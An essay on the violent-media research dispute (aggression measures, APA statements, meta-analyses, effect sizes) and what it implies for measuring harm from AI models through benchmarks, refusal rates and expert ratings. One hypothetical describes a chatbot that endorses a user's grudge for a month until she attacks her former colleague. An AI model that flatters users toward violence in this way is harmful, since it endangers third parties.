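# What the dispute over violent media implies for estimating harm from AI model outputs

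## The dispute over violent media and the claims made about AI models

Since the 1950s psychologists have studied whether violent films, television programmes and video games make people more aggressive. They still disagree, and much of the disagreement is over what to measure, how large an effect must be to matter, and how far to trust a literature that may be missing unwelcome results. People who build, regulate or criticize artificial intelligence now have a related dispute about AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models answer almost any request in fluent text, and some of that text might help a person do harm or lead a person to attempt it. Direct evidence of either effect is hard to get, for reasons that media researchers know well.

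### From television to video games

Anderson, Berkowitz and colleagues (2003) trace American politicians' worry about television violence in *The Influence of Media Violence on Youth*, from the Kefauver hearings of 1954 to 1972, when Surgeon General Jesse Steinfeld told Congress that televised violence had an adverse effect on "certain members of our society". In 2000 six professional bodies, including the American Medical Association and the American Psychological Association (APA), signed a joint statement that the research pointed overwhelmingly to a causal connection between media violence and aggressive behaviour in some children. By 2003 Anderson and colleagues considered the scientific debate "essentially over".

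Most of the research behind that verdict concerned aggression, which psychologists define as any behaviour intended to harm another person. A cutting remark, a malicious rumour, a shove and a stabbing all qualify. Angry feelings and hostile thoughts do not, because they are not behaviour. Violence is physical aggression that carries a significant risk of serious injury, though Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed line between it and milder aggression.

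A finding about aggression does not carry over to violence without further evidence. Experimenters cannot ethically provoke a serious assault, so they measure milder acts, and serious crimes are so rare that a survey of a few hundred students will record hardly any. Anderson and colleagues respond that laboratory measures correlate with physical aggression outside the laboratory, and that unusually aggressive children are more likely than others to become violent later, although most never do. Both points concern which people are aggressive, while the dispute is about what a film or game does to a given person. Even if people who shout often are also more likely to hit someone, a noisy room can make everyone shout without making anyone hit.

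The main theory behind the claim that violent media increases aggression is the General Aggression Model, which the psychologists Craig Anderson and Brad Bushman developed in the early 2000s. According to the model, a violent scene has short-term effects: it activates aggressive thoughts, stirs up hostile feelings and raises physiological arousal, each of which makes an aggressive act more likely. Over time, each scene also serves as a learning trial. A player who rehearses retaliating against insults often enough comes to do it without thinking, and may start to see an accidental bump in a corridor as deliberate. Habitual aggression also changes how other children treat the player, which can reinforce the habit.

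Only the first of these short-run routes, through thoughts, depends on the violence itself. A difficult puzzle can make a player angry and a racing game can raise their heart rate, so a fair test has to compare a violent game with a peaceful one that is equally frustrating and exciting.

Games became the main subject after 1999, when two students who had played the shooting game Doom murdered thirteen people at Columbine High School in Colorado. *Violent Video Games, Sexist Video Games, and the Law* (Ferguson, 2018) describes a sparse and cautious literature before the massacre, followed by a steep rise in publications and comparisons to smoking and lung cancer. About eleven states and municipalities passed laws to restrict minors' access to violent games. Courts rejected every such law they reviewed, including one that reached the Supreme Court in 2011.

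Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, has been the most persistent sceptic. He complains that researchers call any game in which one character attacks another a "violent video game", even Pac-Man. He also cites experiments in which the effect on aggression disappeared once researchers matched the games for competitiveness, frustration or difficulty.

### How researchers test the claim

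In an experiment, researchers randomly assign volunteers to play a violent or a non-violent game, then measure an aggressive act, such as how severely each volunteer punishes an opponent in a contest. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference between them must come from the games or from chance. However, these experiments measure only mild acts over a short time.

A cross-sectional study surveys people at a single point in time. Researchers ask what games they play and how often they get into fights, then look for a connection. They can ask about serious acts, but they cannot tell which came first, because aggressive teenagers may prefer violent games. Boys may also play more violent games and fight more than girls do, which would produce a connection even if neither habit affected the other.

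Longitudinal studies follow the same people over months or years. Researchers measure how aggressive each participant is at the start, then test whether those who play more violent games become more aggressive than their starting level would predict. This partly addresses whether the gaming or the aggression came first, but an unmeasured factor, such as a troubled home, could still cause both the gaming and the later aggression.

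A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. It can detect effects too small for any single study to establish. Its result also reflects any flaws in those studies and any bias in how they were selected.

Researchers need a common scale to average results, and in this field they mostly use the correlation, r. It runs from -1 to 1, with 0 for no association, and its square gives the share of variation that two variables have in common. An r of .20 between playing and aggression means that they share 4% of their variation. Studies of rare events more often report a risk ratio, the rate of an outcome in one group divided by the rate in another. If 2 in every 1,000 heavy players commit an assault in a given year, compared with 1 in every 1,000 other people, the risk ratio is 2, even though 998 of every 1,000 heavy players assault no one.

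Every such estimate is partly affected by chance. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. In 2018, Prescott, Sargent and Hull combined 24 longitudinal studies covering more than 17,000 participants with average ages from 9 to 19. After adjusting for earlier aggression, they estimated the effect of violent games on later physical aggression at 0.113, on a scale much like that of r. Assuming that all the studies measured one common effect, the confidence interval ran from 0.098 to 0.128, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the result. However, the interval does not account for unmeasured causes such as a troubled home. Ferguson, citing longitudinal studies that control for family, personality and mental health, concludes that the long-term influence is minimal.

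Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. The psychologist Joseph Hilgard gives an example from this field on his blog, Crystal Prison Zone (2017). If violent games raise aggression in experiments by r = .21, a study needs 140 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If the true figure is .08, it needs 960, and a study with 140 would find no significant difference about three times in four. A nonsignificant result is weak evidence that an effect is absent when the study had little chance of detecting it.

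### The 2010 meta-analysis and its critics

Craig Anderson and colleagues combined experiments with cross-sectional and longitudinal studies, from Japan as well as Western countries, in *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (2010). They concluded that exposure to violent games was "a causal risk factor" for aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings, and found little sign of publication bias, which arises when studies with certain results are more likely to be published. The average correlation was .19 across all the studies and .24 in the most rigorous, according to Mind Hacks' contemporary summary, *Violent video games*. Squaring those correlations gives 3.6% and 5.8% of the variation in aggression.

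Ferguson and Kilburn (2010), in *Much Ado About Nothing*, replied in the same journal. They objected that Anderson's team had relied on simple correlations where better controlled estimates were available, and that several other flaws probably inflated the result. Even so, they argued, the final estimate, which they gave as r = .15, indicated only a weak effect. (Hilgard and colleagues later reanalysed the experiments and concluded that publication bias had probably led to an overestimate.)

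The two sides thus differed less in their numbers than in their language. A correlation of .15 corresponds to about 2% of the variation, and one of .19 to just under 4%. The two sides disagreed about whether a correlation of that size reflected a cause at all and whether it was large enough to worry about.

The results of expert surveys depend heavily on how the question is worded, so people can find figures to support either claiming or denying a consensus. Ferguson compares several surveys. In one that Bushman and colleagues published in 2015, 58% of respondents agreed that exposure to violent media has a causal relationship with aggression, but only 35% agreed that media violence is a major factor in real-life violence. In a 2017 survey by Ferguson and a co-author, 15% of scholars agreed that violent games cause youth assaults.

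### The statements of the American Psychological Association

The APA has taken a formal position three times. *Testimony of Dr. Elizabeth Carll* (Carll, 2006), given to a Senate subcommittee, includes the full text of the August 2005 resolution. In it, the APA cited research suggesting that violent games increase aggressive behaviour, aggressive thoughts and angry feelings, and promised to push for less violence in games marketed to children. The APA also suggested that games may increase aggression more than television does, because players practise violent acts, repeat them and are rewarded for them. It based that comparison on learning theory and cited no direct measurement of the difference.

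While the APA was reviewing its policy in 2013, 228 media scholars, psychologists and criminologists sent it an open letter asking it to reconsider (*Letter to APA on policy statement on violent media*, Stetson University, 2013). The APA's task force still concluded in 2015 that violent games were a risk factor for aggression, but it found too few studies to examine any link with delinquency or crime. The APA's resolution that year contained the same limit. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a passage in which the APA explained that not all aggression is violence and that too little research had examined whether games cause lethal violence.

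Critics disputed even the part about aggression. In *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association’s 2015 Task Force*, Ferguson and colleagues had difficulty reproducing the task force's meta-analysis because it included some studies that did not appear to contain relevant data and left out many other available studies. In their own calculation, published in 2020, they found a negligible relationship with aggressive behaviour and small ones with aggressive feelings and thoughts.

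The APA revised its resolution in March 2020, after politicians and journalists had cited the 2015 version as proof that games cause mass shootings. The revision changed little on aggression, and the task force still described the effect as "consistent and, on average, small" (quoted in Gamepur). The APA now stated that there was "insufficient scientific evidence to support a causal link" between games and violence, and it warned against attributing mass shootings to games.

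Many readers took the APA's 2020 resolution as a finding that no link exists between violent games and violent behaviour. Desatoff (2020), in *Devs discuss violence as APA reaffirms that there's no link*, reported it that way to the games industry. GamesIndustry.biz's *APA reaffirms stance on video games and violent behaviour* reported that there was no "causal" link, although the resolution also described a small, reliable association between violent games and acts such as yelling and pushing. Technology Liberation Front's *The APA's Welcome New Statement on Video Game Violence* (2020) described the APA as slowly reversing course. It compared the APA's 2015 announcement about aggression with its 2020 sentence about violent behaviour as if both concerned the same outcome.

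The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why We Need to Return to the Question of the Effects* (2024) points out that readers who took the APA to deny that violent games contribute to violence added a certainty the APA had not expressed. The experimental research leaves it unclear whether they contribute, or how much. The APA is partly to blame for the misreading, because it also wrote that attributing violence to games "is not scientifically sound", which a hurried reader could easily take for a denial. But we would expect the APA to write this if nobody knew the effect, since an unknown effect is no basis for explaining a particular shooting.

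Researchers still have not settled the matter. In Scientific American's 2026 article *GTA has always raised anxieties over video games and violence*, Bushman argues that players become numb to violent images and come to think of aggression as "no big deal", though he ranks provocation as a more important risk factor than games. Ferguson replies that emotional reactions to a game rarely last. He also points out that the rate of violent crime in the United States fell by 49% between 1993 and 2022, while video games became a normal part of teenage life. Bushman answers that the rate would have fallen further without violent games.

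The national crime trend cannot settle the dispute, because many things besides video games affect crime and nobody can observe the same country over the same years without the games. The trend is evidence against any claim that games produce a large wave of violence, but Bushman is not making that claim.

### Two kinds of claim about AI models

Arguments about harm from AI models lack the same comparison. One kind of claim concerns uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's ability to do something harmful beyond what their other resources would allow. A man who cannot program might ask a model for software to steal his neighbours' passwords and get a working program. The uplift is the difference between what he manages with the model and what he would have managed with a search engine, online forums and some patience. If he could have downloaded a similar program in ten minutes,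 the uplift is small, even if the model's answer looks alarming.

The other kind of claim concerns incitement, which here means moving someone towards a harmful act they would not otherwise have attempted (American law uses the word more narrowly). A woman with a grudge against a former colleague talks to a chatbot every evening for a month. The chatbot agrees that he ruined her career and deserves to suffer for it, and one night she drives to his house and attacks him. Calling this incitement means claiming that she would not have attacked him without those conversations. Her chat history cannot establish that by itself, just as a copy of Doom in a killer's bedroom cannot establish whether the game contributed to the killing.

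Media researchers have mostly studied incitement, with content that was the same for everyone who bought it. A chatbot can fit its words to one user's grievance and give instructions the user can carry out the same day. Those differences might make harm more likely or easier to trace. They might also make findings about films and games a poor guide to harm from chatbots. The main question is therefore what evidence a claim of uplift or incitement should require before anyone believes it, and before anyone restricts a model because of it. A second question is how much the long dispute over violent media can help answer the first.

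## Whether a laboratory measure stands for real harm

Experimenters who study violent media record mild acts as proxies for violence. People who test AI models also rely on proxies, because they cannot give a model to a criminal and wait to see what harm results. How much we can learn about harm from a proxy depends on two properties that people often confuse.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. External validity is the degree to which a finding holds for people, settings and acts outside the study. Suppose researchers use a driving simulator to test whether a cold remedy makes people drive worse. If the scores mostly reflect how often the volunteers play racing games, the simulator lacks construct validity as a test of driving. If it does measure driving skill, the finding may still lack external validity. People made drowsy by the remedy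 might drive more slowly on a real road, or stay at home, so that it causes no extra crashes.

### The Competitive Reaction Time Task

The usual measure of aggression in experiments with adults is the Competitive Reaction Time Task. Psychologists adapted it from a 1967 procedure in which volunteers believed they were giving an opponent electric shocks. Most psychologists now use noise instead, which is easier to administer and raises fewer ethical concerns.

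*Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression* (Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues, 2021) describes one version. The experimenter tells a volunteer that they will compete against another person to react faster. The opponent doesn't exist, though some experimenters introduce the volunteer to a supposed rival or pretend to check whether the rival is ready. Before each round, the volunteer moves two sliders, each running from 0 to 10, to set the volume and duration of a noise blast for the opponent, up to 100 decibels for five seconds. A rectangle on the screen then changes from yellow to red, and the volunteer clicks on it as fast as possible.

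The computer assigns wins and losses on a preset schedule, except that very slow clicks always lose, which keeps the contest believable. Volunteers hear a blast supposedly chosen by their opponent when they lose, and believe the opponent hears theirs when they win. After 25 or 30 rounds, the experimenter converts each volunteer's blast settings into an aggression score.

Whether a loud blast is aggression depends on why the volunteer chose it. McCarthy and Elson (2018), in *A Conceptual Review of Lab-Based Aggression Paradigms*, count an act as aggression only if the person intends harm and believes the other person wants to avoid it. A volunteer who picks an unpleasant noise out of spite meets both conditions. But another may want to win, and Lobbestael's team tells volunteers that the noise could affect the opponent's performance in the next round. A third may send one very loud blast as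 a warning, since the task offers no way to talk. A fourth may have guessed the purpose of the experiment and be trying to help the researchers.

The opponent's supposed choices also affect the volume volunteers set. Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014), in *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, examined how volunteers' settings changed from round to round. The outcome of the previous round and the blast the opponent had set accounted for 39% of the variation in volume in one dataset and 13% in another. Answering a loud blast with a loud blast may well be aggression, but it is a reaction to the opponent, and researchers want to measure the effect of the game.

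A more harmful task would settle some of these doubts, but McCarthy and Elson suspect that a task just harmful enough for everyone to recognize it as aggression would already be about as harmful as a laboratory can allow.

### Many scores from one contest

A volunteer who completes 25 rounds produces 50 numbers, and Elson and colleagues counted at least 13 ways that researchers have reduced them to a single score. Some researchers used only the first round, because the opponent has not yet provoked the volunteer. Others averaged the volume over all rounds, or multiplied it by the duration, the square root of the duration or the logarithm of the duration. Others counted how often a volunteer chose a volume of 8 or more. Many gave no detailed reason for their choice. Lobbestael and colleagues report that by 2016 Elson had found 157 scoring methods in 130 publications, and that most of the methods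 had appeared only once.

Elson and colleagues applied the published scores to three experiments that members of their team had run. In the largest, 214 students completed a quest in a role-playing game, either by violence or by stealth. None of the 13 scores differed significantly between the groups.

In the second, 84 people played a shooting game. Half used a grenade launcher and saw gory deaths, and the other half fired tennis balls from a toy gun. Eleven of the 13 scores showed no significant difference. But players of the violent version chose more very loud blasts, and a gap that large would arise less than once in 1,000 experiments if the version had no effect. Elson and colleagues found that the average volume hardly changed because these players also chose more very quiet blasts. A researcher could therefore report that the violent game increased aggression, reduced it or had no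 effect, depending on whether they counted loud blasts, counted quiet ones or took the average.

The count of quiet blasts was not among the 13 published scores, so the finding of reduced aggression shows that the data could produce such a result, but not that anyone was likely to publish it. The conflict between the other two results is more troubling because researchers had used both scores before.

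The third experiment compared 76 people who had won or lost a football video game. Aggression could be scored only in ways that left out volume, and on one of the six scores, losing made people significantly more aggressive. A researcher who can choose among such results after seeing them can support almost any hypothesis, a danger common to much of psychology.

Defenders of the task can reasonably reply that researchers use different scores because they ask different questions. A study of unprovoked aggression has reason to use the first round, while a study of revenge does not. The choice of score may also matter less than Elson's examples suggest. *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* (2019) reanalyzed four samples, 600 people in all, to compare how different scores related to personality traits. The size and direction of those relations varied modestly, and most scores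 gave similar overall profiles.

That is more reassuring about using the task to find out which people are more aggressive than about using it in experiments with games. Two scores can rank volunteers in much the same order and still give different results for a small difference between two groups, which is what a media experiment has to detect.

Lobbestael and colleagues tried to replace the many scores with one method. They analysed 423 people who had completed 30 rounds, to see which settings rose and fell together. Settings chosen before the volunteer first heard a blast formed one group, and those chosen afterwards formed another. They recommend averaging each group separately, as measures of unprovoked and provoked aggression. Both averages correlated with how aggressive people said they were in everyday life. However, the settings did not form these two groups in a separate sample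 who had completed 25 rounds, where a single average fitted better.

A standard score takes away the freedom to pick a convenient result. It cannot establish that the result concerns aggression outside the laboratory.

### Noise blasts and violent acts

The evidence on whether a laboratory measure stands for real harm is mixed. Lobbestael and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that people choose louder and longer noise blasts when provoked or after drinking alcohol, both of which are known to increase aggression. *Validating a Standardized Approach to the Taylor Aggression Paradigm* describes two experiments, with 177 and 167 people, in which the researchers fixed their analyses in advance. Scores agreed with those from other laboratory measures and rose after provocation, but the evidence for external validity was mixed.

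Lobbestael and colleagues also argue for the task on the grounds that violent scenes affect its scores much as they affect real physical aggression. This argument is circular in the dispute over violent media, because critics doubt that violent scenes cause real physical aggression at all.

In *Examining the validity of the modified Taylor competitive reaction time test*, Ferguson and Rueda (2009) asked 103 students how often they had committed violent crimes or assaulted a partner, then had them do the task. Noise volume had a correlation of -.05 with violent crime and .13 with partner assault. Ferguson and Rueda had decided to accept only correlations of at least .40 as evidence of validity.

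That is a demanding threshold, especially in a sample of students, few of whom commit serious violence. With only 103 people, the true correlation with violent crime could plausibly be between about -.24 and .14. The study is therefore consistent with a weak connection, but it makes a strong one unlikely among students, the group most media experiments test.

Two behaviours can share a cause and still be different behaviours. This weakens some defenders' argument that the task must be valid because aggressive people choose louder blasts. Elson and colleagues relay an example from the psychologists Tedeschi and Quigley. Hot weather makes people drink more water outside the laboratory, and heat makes them rate others more harshly inside it, but nobody would conclude that drinking water is a kind of harsh judgement.

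### Violent films and recorded assaults

Economists have avoided the noise blast by using crime records. *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (Dahl and DellaVigna, 2009) compared the size of the American audience for violent films with the assaults that police recorded on the same days. The study relied on sharp changes in that audience from one weekend to the next. Between 1995 and 2004, up to 12 million people saw a strongly violent film on some weekends, and almost nobody did on others.

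Assaults fell when more people watched violent films. For each additional million viewers, assaults between 6 p.m. and midnight were 1.3% lower for strongly violent films and 1.1% lower for mildly violent ones. Between midnight and 6 a.m., after the films had ended, assaults were 1.9% and 2.1% lower, respectively. Non-violent films had no significant effect. Dahl and DellaVigna estimate that violent films prevented about 1,000 assaults on an average weekend.

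Rain or a holiday might fill cinemas and also keep people from fighting, so Dahl and DellaVigna adjusted for the season, holidays, weather and popular television broadcasts. They also predicted each weekend's audience from the following weekend's, to remove the influence of anything particular to a single day. These adjustments made the estimated decline in assaults larger. Assaults did not rise over the next three weeks, so they had not simply been postponed.

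They explain the evening result by noting that a person sitting in a cinema cannot assault anyone outside it. This could produce such a large drop only if violent people were especially likely to attend violent films. A million viewers are about one in 300 Americans. If potential offenders attended at the same rate as everyone else, and a film occupied half the evening, assaults would fall by only about 0.17%. The observed 1.3% drop implies that potential offenders attended strongly violent films at more than seven times that rate. Household spending records show part of this difference, since young single men were nearly three times as common in those audiences as in the population, but the rest is inferred from the drop in assaults.

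The decline after midnight needs another explanation, and Dahl and DellaVigna propose that filmgoers drank less alcohol. American cinemas rarely serve it, and an evening at a film leaves less time for drinking. In line with this, the decline was larger for assaults involving alcohol or drugs. It was also two to three times larger among offenders aged 21 to 24, who can drink legally, than among those aged 17 to 20.

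This is consistent with the laboratory experiments, which measure the effect of watching a violent film instead of a peaceful one, whereas the crime data reflect the effect of watching a violent film instead of whatever the viewers would otherwise have done. Suppose a group of young men would commit ten assaults after a night in bars, three after a peaceful film and four after a violent one. An experimenter who compares the two films will correctly find that the violent one increases assaults by a third. But if the men would otherwise have gone to bars, watching the violent film reduces assaults from ten to four.

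Dahl and DellaVigna also found weak evidence of the laboratory effect. Strongly violent films attract more potential offenders than mildly violent ones, so they should prevent more assaults by keeping those people occupied. After midnight, however, they prevented slightly fewer. This discrepancy suggests that the films arouse aggression in some viewers, with an effect about a third as large as that of keeping them occupied. The estimate depends on assumptions about who was in the audience, and chance alone would produce a discrepancy this large about 8% of the time.

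Later work supports the general idea more than the exact numbers. Engelstätter, Cunningham and Ward (2011), in *Understanding the Effects of Violent Video Games on Violent Crime*, found the same two opposing effects for games, and the time people spent playing again mattered more than the content. *Advertising, Movies and Crime* breaks the film data down by local market and reports that violent crime fell in some markets, rose in others and did not change significantly in the rest, so a national average can hide places where violent films do harm.

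The film study also covers only a few weeks. If watching violent films for years slowly changes how people respond to insults, as the General Aggression Model predicts, neither this study nor a laboratory experiment would detect the change.

### The argument from falling crime

The national crime trend appeals to sceptics partly because it covers those years. Besides the 49% fall in violent crime, Scientific American reports an estimated murder rate of 4.1 per 100,000 people in 2025, the same as in 1955. By late 2023, 85% of American teenagers were playing video games.

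The decline in violent crime tells us little about whether games had a modest effect. Suppose that games had raised violent crime by 5% by 2022, which would mean a great many additional assaults. Without games, crime would have fallen by about 51% instead of 49%. Researchers could detect that difference only if they knew the effect of every other cause of the decline almost exactly.

Bushman's reply, that crime would have fallen further without violent games, is a reasonable defence but not evidence for his view, because he could say the same whatever the crime rate had done. Dahl and DellaVigna could get better evidence because film audiences rose and fell hundreds of times, which gave them many comparisons, while video games spread only once.

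### A ladder of measures for AI models

Claims about AI models often rest on measures further removed from real harm than a noise blast is. A developer may report that a model answers difficult questions about computer intrusion, and a reader may conclude that it will help criminals. Several steps separate that result from that conclusion, and each needs its own evidence. The table sets out these steps for the man from the previous section who wants to steal his neighbours' passwords.

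| Step | Example | What must also be true to reach the next step |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers a test question | It scores well on an exam about password-stealing software | Ordinary users can get such answers from it and understand them |
| A person answers with the model's help | Beginners with the model outscore beginners with a search engine | Lack of knowledge is what stops people, and not lack of practical skill or patience |
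| A person completes a task | Beginners with the model build a program that works on a test computer | People who intend harm would use the model and get as far as the volunteers did |
| Someone attempts harm | The man uses his program against a neighbour | The attempt succeeds against real defences |
| Harm occurs | The neighbour loses money | To blame the model, the loss would not have happened without it |

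*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes Messick's 1989 proposal that construct validity lies in the evidence and assumptions that connect a measurement to its interpretation and use. On that view, an exam score can be a valid measure of what a model knows about password theft but not of how many passwords it will help people steal.

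Benchmark scores belong on the first step. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models, and the score is usually the share a model gets right. Even the claim that this share measures an ability needs support. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) points out that the questions may have appeared in the model's training data, or the answer key may contain mistakes. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks and found recurring problems in how their designers defined abilities, chose tasks and scored answers.

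*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a benchmark can also give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. For example, in Ferguson and Rueda's study, the volume settings for the noise blasts were highly consistent across the 25 rounds but had almost no relation to violence.

A refusal rate is the share of a set of harmful requests that a model declines. It applies only to those requests as worded, and it does not measure whether the model's answers would help anyone cause harm. A model that answers every request with nonsense has a refusal rate of zero, but its answers help nobody. A model that refuses 99 versions of a request and answers the hundredth correctly has a rate of 99%, but a persistent user needs only that one answer. A developer who treats the rate as a measure of safety is assuming that real users word their requests much as the testers do and give up as easily.

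For an expert rating, a specialist reads a model's answer and judges whether it is accurate, complete and dangerous. This identifies nonsensical answers, which a refusal rate misses. But specialists may fill gaps in the instructions without noticing, so a biologist may find a protocol clear that a novice could not follow without contaminating the samples. The rating also does not show whether the same instructions could be found with a short search.

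These measures can overstate or understate harm. A low benchmark score may understate it if the model was tested without the tools its users have, and a high refusal rate may understate it if users can easily get around the refusals. Showing that a proxy is weak does not show that the harm is small.

Testers must also choose how to summarize their results, as Elson's team did with the noise blasts. The average harmfulness rating across 1,000 answers may be low because 990 are useless, even if the other ten would help someone do serious damage. For rare and severe harms, the number of very harmful answers matters more than the average. Testers should decide which summary to report before they see the answers.

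The film study suggests that the effect on real violence also depends on what people would otherwise be doing. An experiment might find that an hour with a chatbot that agrees with everything leaves angry people angrier than an hour with one that does not. The chatbot could still reduce violence if those people would otherwise have spent the hour drinking, or in a forum full of people who share their grudge. The experiment is therefore a more reliable guide for choosing between two versions of the chatbot than for deciding whether to withdraw it, which requires knowing what its users would do instead.

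For common harms, researchers can sometimes observe the top step directly. If a popular model went offline for a day, they could check whether recorded fraud fell, as Dahl and DellaVigna checked assaults on weekends without a violent film. That would not work for biological weapon attacks, which are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence about any model. For these, researchers have to work from the lower steps and test the assumptions between them one at a time.

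## How large an effect must be to matter

Even if everyone trusted the measure of aggression, researchers would still have to decide how large an increase matters. Two meta-analyses of longitudinal studies produced similar estimates but opposite conclusions.

### Two readings of a small number

Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018), in *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression*, included only studies of overt physical aggression with three months to four years between measurements. Their estimate for violent games was about .11 when they adjusted only for earlier aggression, and .078 (confidence interval .053 to .102) when they also adjusted for every other available factor. Hull said in Dartmouth's *Analysis Links Violent Video Games to Increased Aggression* (2018) that violent games were clearly associated with later increases in physical aggression.

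Hull accepts that the effect is fairly small but denies that it is trivial. In Scientific American's *Do Violent Video Games Trigger Aggression?*, he cites one of his earlier studies, which estimated a similar effect of .083. That study followed children with no recent trips to the principal's office. Over the next eight months, 4.8% of the children who rarely played violent games were sent to the principal for fighting, compared with 9% of those who played them often.

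That is almost double the risk. If the two groups were equally large, the same percentages would produce a correlation of .083, which sounds far less serious. Both figures accurately describe the same children, and even in the group that played often, 91% stayed out of the principal's office.

Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?*, repeated the analysis with newer studies and some that Prescott's team had missed. Their 28 independent samples included about 21,000 young people. They preregistered the analysis, publishing their hypotheses, methods and standard of judgement before they began. The average correlation was .059, with a confidence interval from .034 to .084.

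The two intervals overlap for more than half their length, so the two estimates are compatible. Drummond and colleagues concede that .059 may not look very different from .078, but they point out that the share of variation explained fell by 43%, from 0.608% to 0.348%. The correlation itself fell by only 24%. The 43% figure, which most readers would take for a large drop, is bigger because the share of variation explained is the square of the correlation.

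Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, consider squared correlations misleading because squaring distorts the relative size of effects. They borrow an example in which a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps whichever coins land heads. The dime is worth twice as much as the nickel, and its correlation with the player's winnings is twice as high (.89 against .45). After squaring, the dime explains 80% of the variation in winnings and the nickel 20%, as if a dime were worth four nickels. Critics of media research often quote the squared figure, which makes a small effect look even smaller.

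### Why Drummond and colleagues distrust the average

The stronger part of Drummond's case is that better studies found less. The team gave each study a point for each of six good practices:

- measuring aggression in a standard way that leaves researchers no room to change the scoring
- using a measure that clinicians had validated against outcomes such as arrests
- taking the violence ratings of games from someone other than the players
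- questioning more than one person, such as a parent and a child
- controlling for sex and earlier aggression
- preregistering the analysis

The ten studies with three or more points had an average correlation of .012, with a confidence interval from -.010 to .034, so the true average could be zero. How researchers measured aggression made a particularly large difference. The average was .026 in the 17 studies with a standard measure and .113 in the other 11.

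Drummond's team also checked whether each paper cited any work that conflicted with its hypothesis. The average correlation was .114 in papers that cited none and .032 in the rest. The team suspects that researchers who expect an effect are more likely to find one, perhaps through the choices they make when analysing the data.

These comparisons also have weaknesses. The team decided to analyze the ten best studies separately after seeing the main results, so that analysis was not preregistered. The papers that cited no contrary work may be older, since there used to be less of it to cite, and older studies generally reported larger effects. A clinical checklist may miss a slight increase in shoving because it is designed to identify children with serious problems. Only two of the 28 samples came from preregistered studies. Neither found an effect, but Ferguson wrote or co-wrote both studies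 and the meta-analysis.

Still, the correlation shrank when measurement improved, which is hard to reconcile with a robust effect. Sloppy measurement usually weakens a real correlation by adding random error, so better measurement should have made it larger. A smaller correlation is what we would expect if flexible scoring had inflated the earlier results.

### Fixing a threshold in advance

Statistical significance does not show whether an effect is large enough to matter. In a survey of 21,000 people, even a correlation of .014 would be statistically significant. Researchers can instead set a smallest effect of interest in advance and treat anything below it as too small to matter. They might base it on theory, earlier findings or the cost of acting.

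Drummond and colleagues set their threshold for a meaningful effect at a correlation of .10, a conventional lower limit for a "small" effect in psychology. Their whole confidence interval lies below it, so they concluded that the evidence does not support a meaningful long-term effect. They admit that the threshold is debatable. One of the paper's reviewers wanted about .04 and another wanted about .2. Their estimate of .059 would exceed a threshold of .04, but even the .19 that Craig Anderson's team reported in 2010 would fall below .2.

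They gave two reasons for the threshold. A smaller correlation is unlikely to reflect a noticeable change in behaviour, and flaws in the studies could produce a correlation that small even if games have no effect. These objections call for different evidence. If a flawless study found a correlation of .05, nobody could dismiss it as an artefact, but people could still argue that it was too small to matter. To settle that argument, they would need to know what the extra aggression consisted of and how much harm it did.

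Announcing a threshold in advance at least prevents people from moving it to suit the result. Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026), in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, accuse Teng and Bushman, two defenders of the General Aggression Model, of applying theirs unevenly in a reanalysis of data from Lacko's two-year study of Czech adolescents. They say Teng and Bushman called some effects small when violent games appeared to reduce aggression, but treated even smaller effects as meaningful when they supported the model. The model itself gives no criterion for practical significance. A theory that predicts only that aggression will rise is consistent with a correlation of .3 or .003.

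### The argument over small effects

Mathur and VanderWeele (2019), in *Finding Common Ground in Meta-Analysis "Wars" on Violent Video Games*, tried to reconcile the rival meta-analyses by estimating how the effects were spread across studies, rather than asking whether each average was statistically significant. They concluded that violent games increase aggressive behaviour in the vast majority of settings, but almost always by a small amount. Mathur has also argued that small effects can add up to substantial harm when very many people are exposed.

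Drummond and Sauer replied in *Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence*. Despite the tone of the exchange, both sides accept that the published studies together show a small positive association. Drummond and Sauer think the 2010 meta-analysis overstated it, but after correction for publication bias, the experiments still show a tiny positive effect, close to the one Ferguson found in 2015.

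Researchers disagree about whether violent games cause the aggression associated with them. Drummond and Sauer object to the assumption that even tiny effects are real, and compare them with results from research on extrasensory perception, the supposed ability to perceive things without using the senses. Meta-analyses of that research also find small, statistically significant effects. If extrasensory perception does not exist, flaws in the studies must have produced those effects, and similar flaws might explain the results about games.

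This comparison shows that a small positive average can appear without a real effect, but not that this happened with games. We have strong independent reasons to doubt that people can read minds and no comparable reason to doubt that a violent game could make someone slightly more aggressive. However, that plausibility does not make the studies any better. The Association for Psychological Science's *More Common Ground Than Conflict in Video Game Data* notes that Mathur and VanderWeele did not claim to have resolved the disputes over method. Their finding of agreement therefore leaves open whether the average for games reflects a real effect.

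Drummond and colleagues raise a related worry about what the psychologist Paul Meehl called the "crud factor". Almost everything about people is slightly correlated with almost everything else, for reasons nobody has traced, and a large enough sample will make those correlations statistically significant. They therefore write that the case for restricting games to protect young people's mental health may be no stronger than a case for restricting potatoes or eyeglasses.

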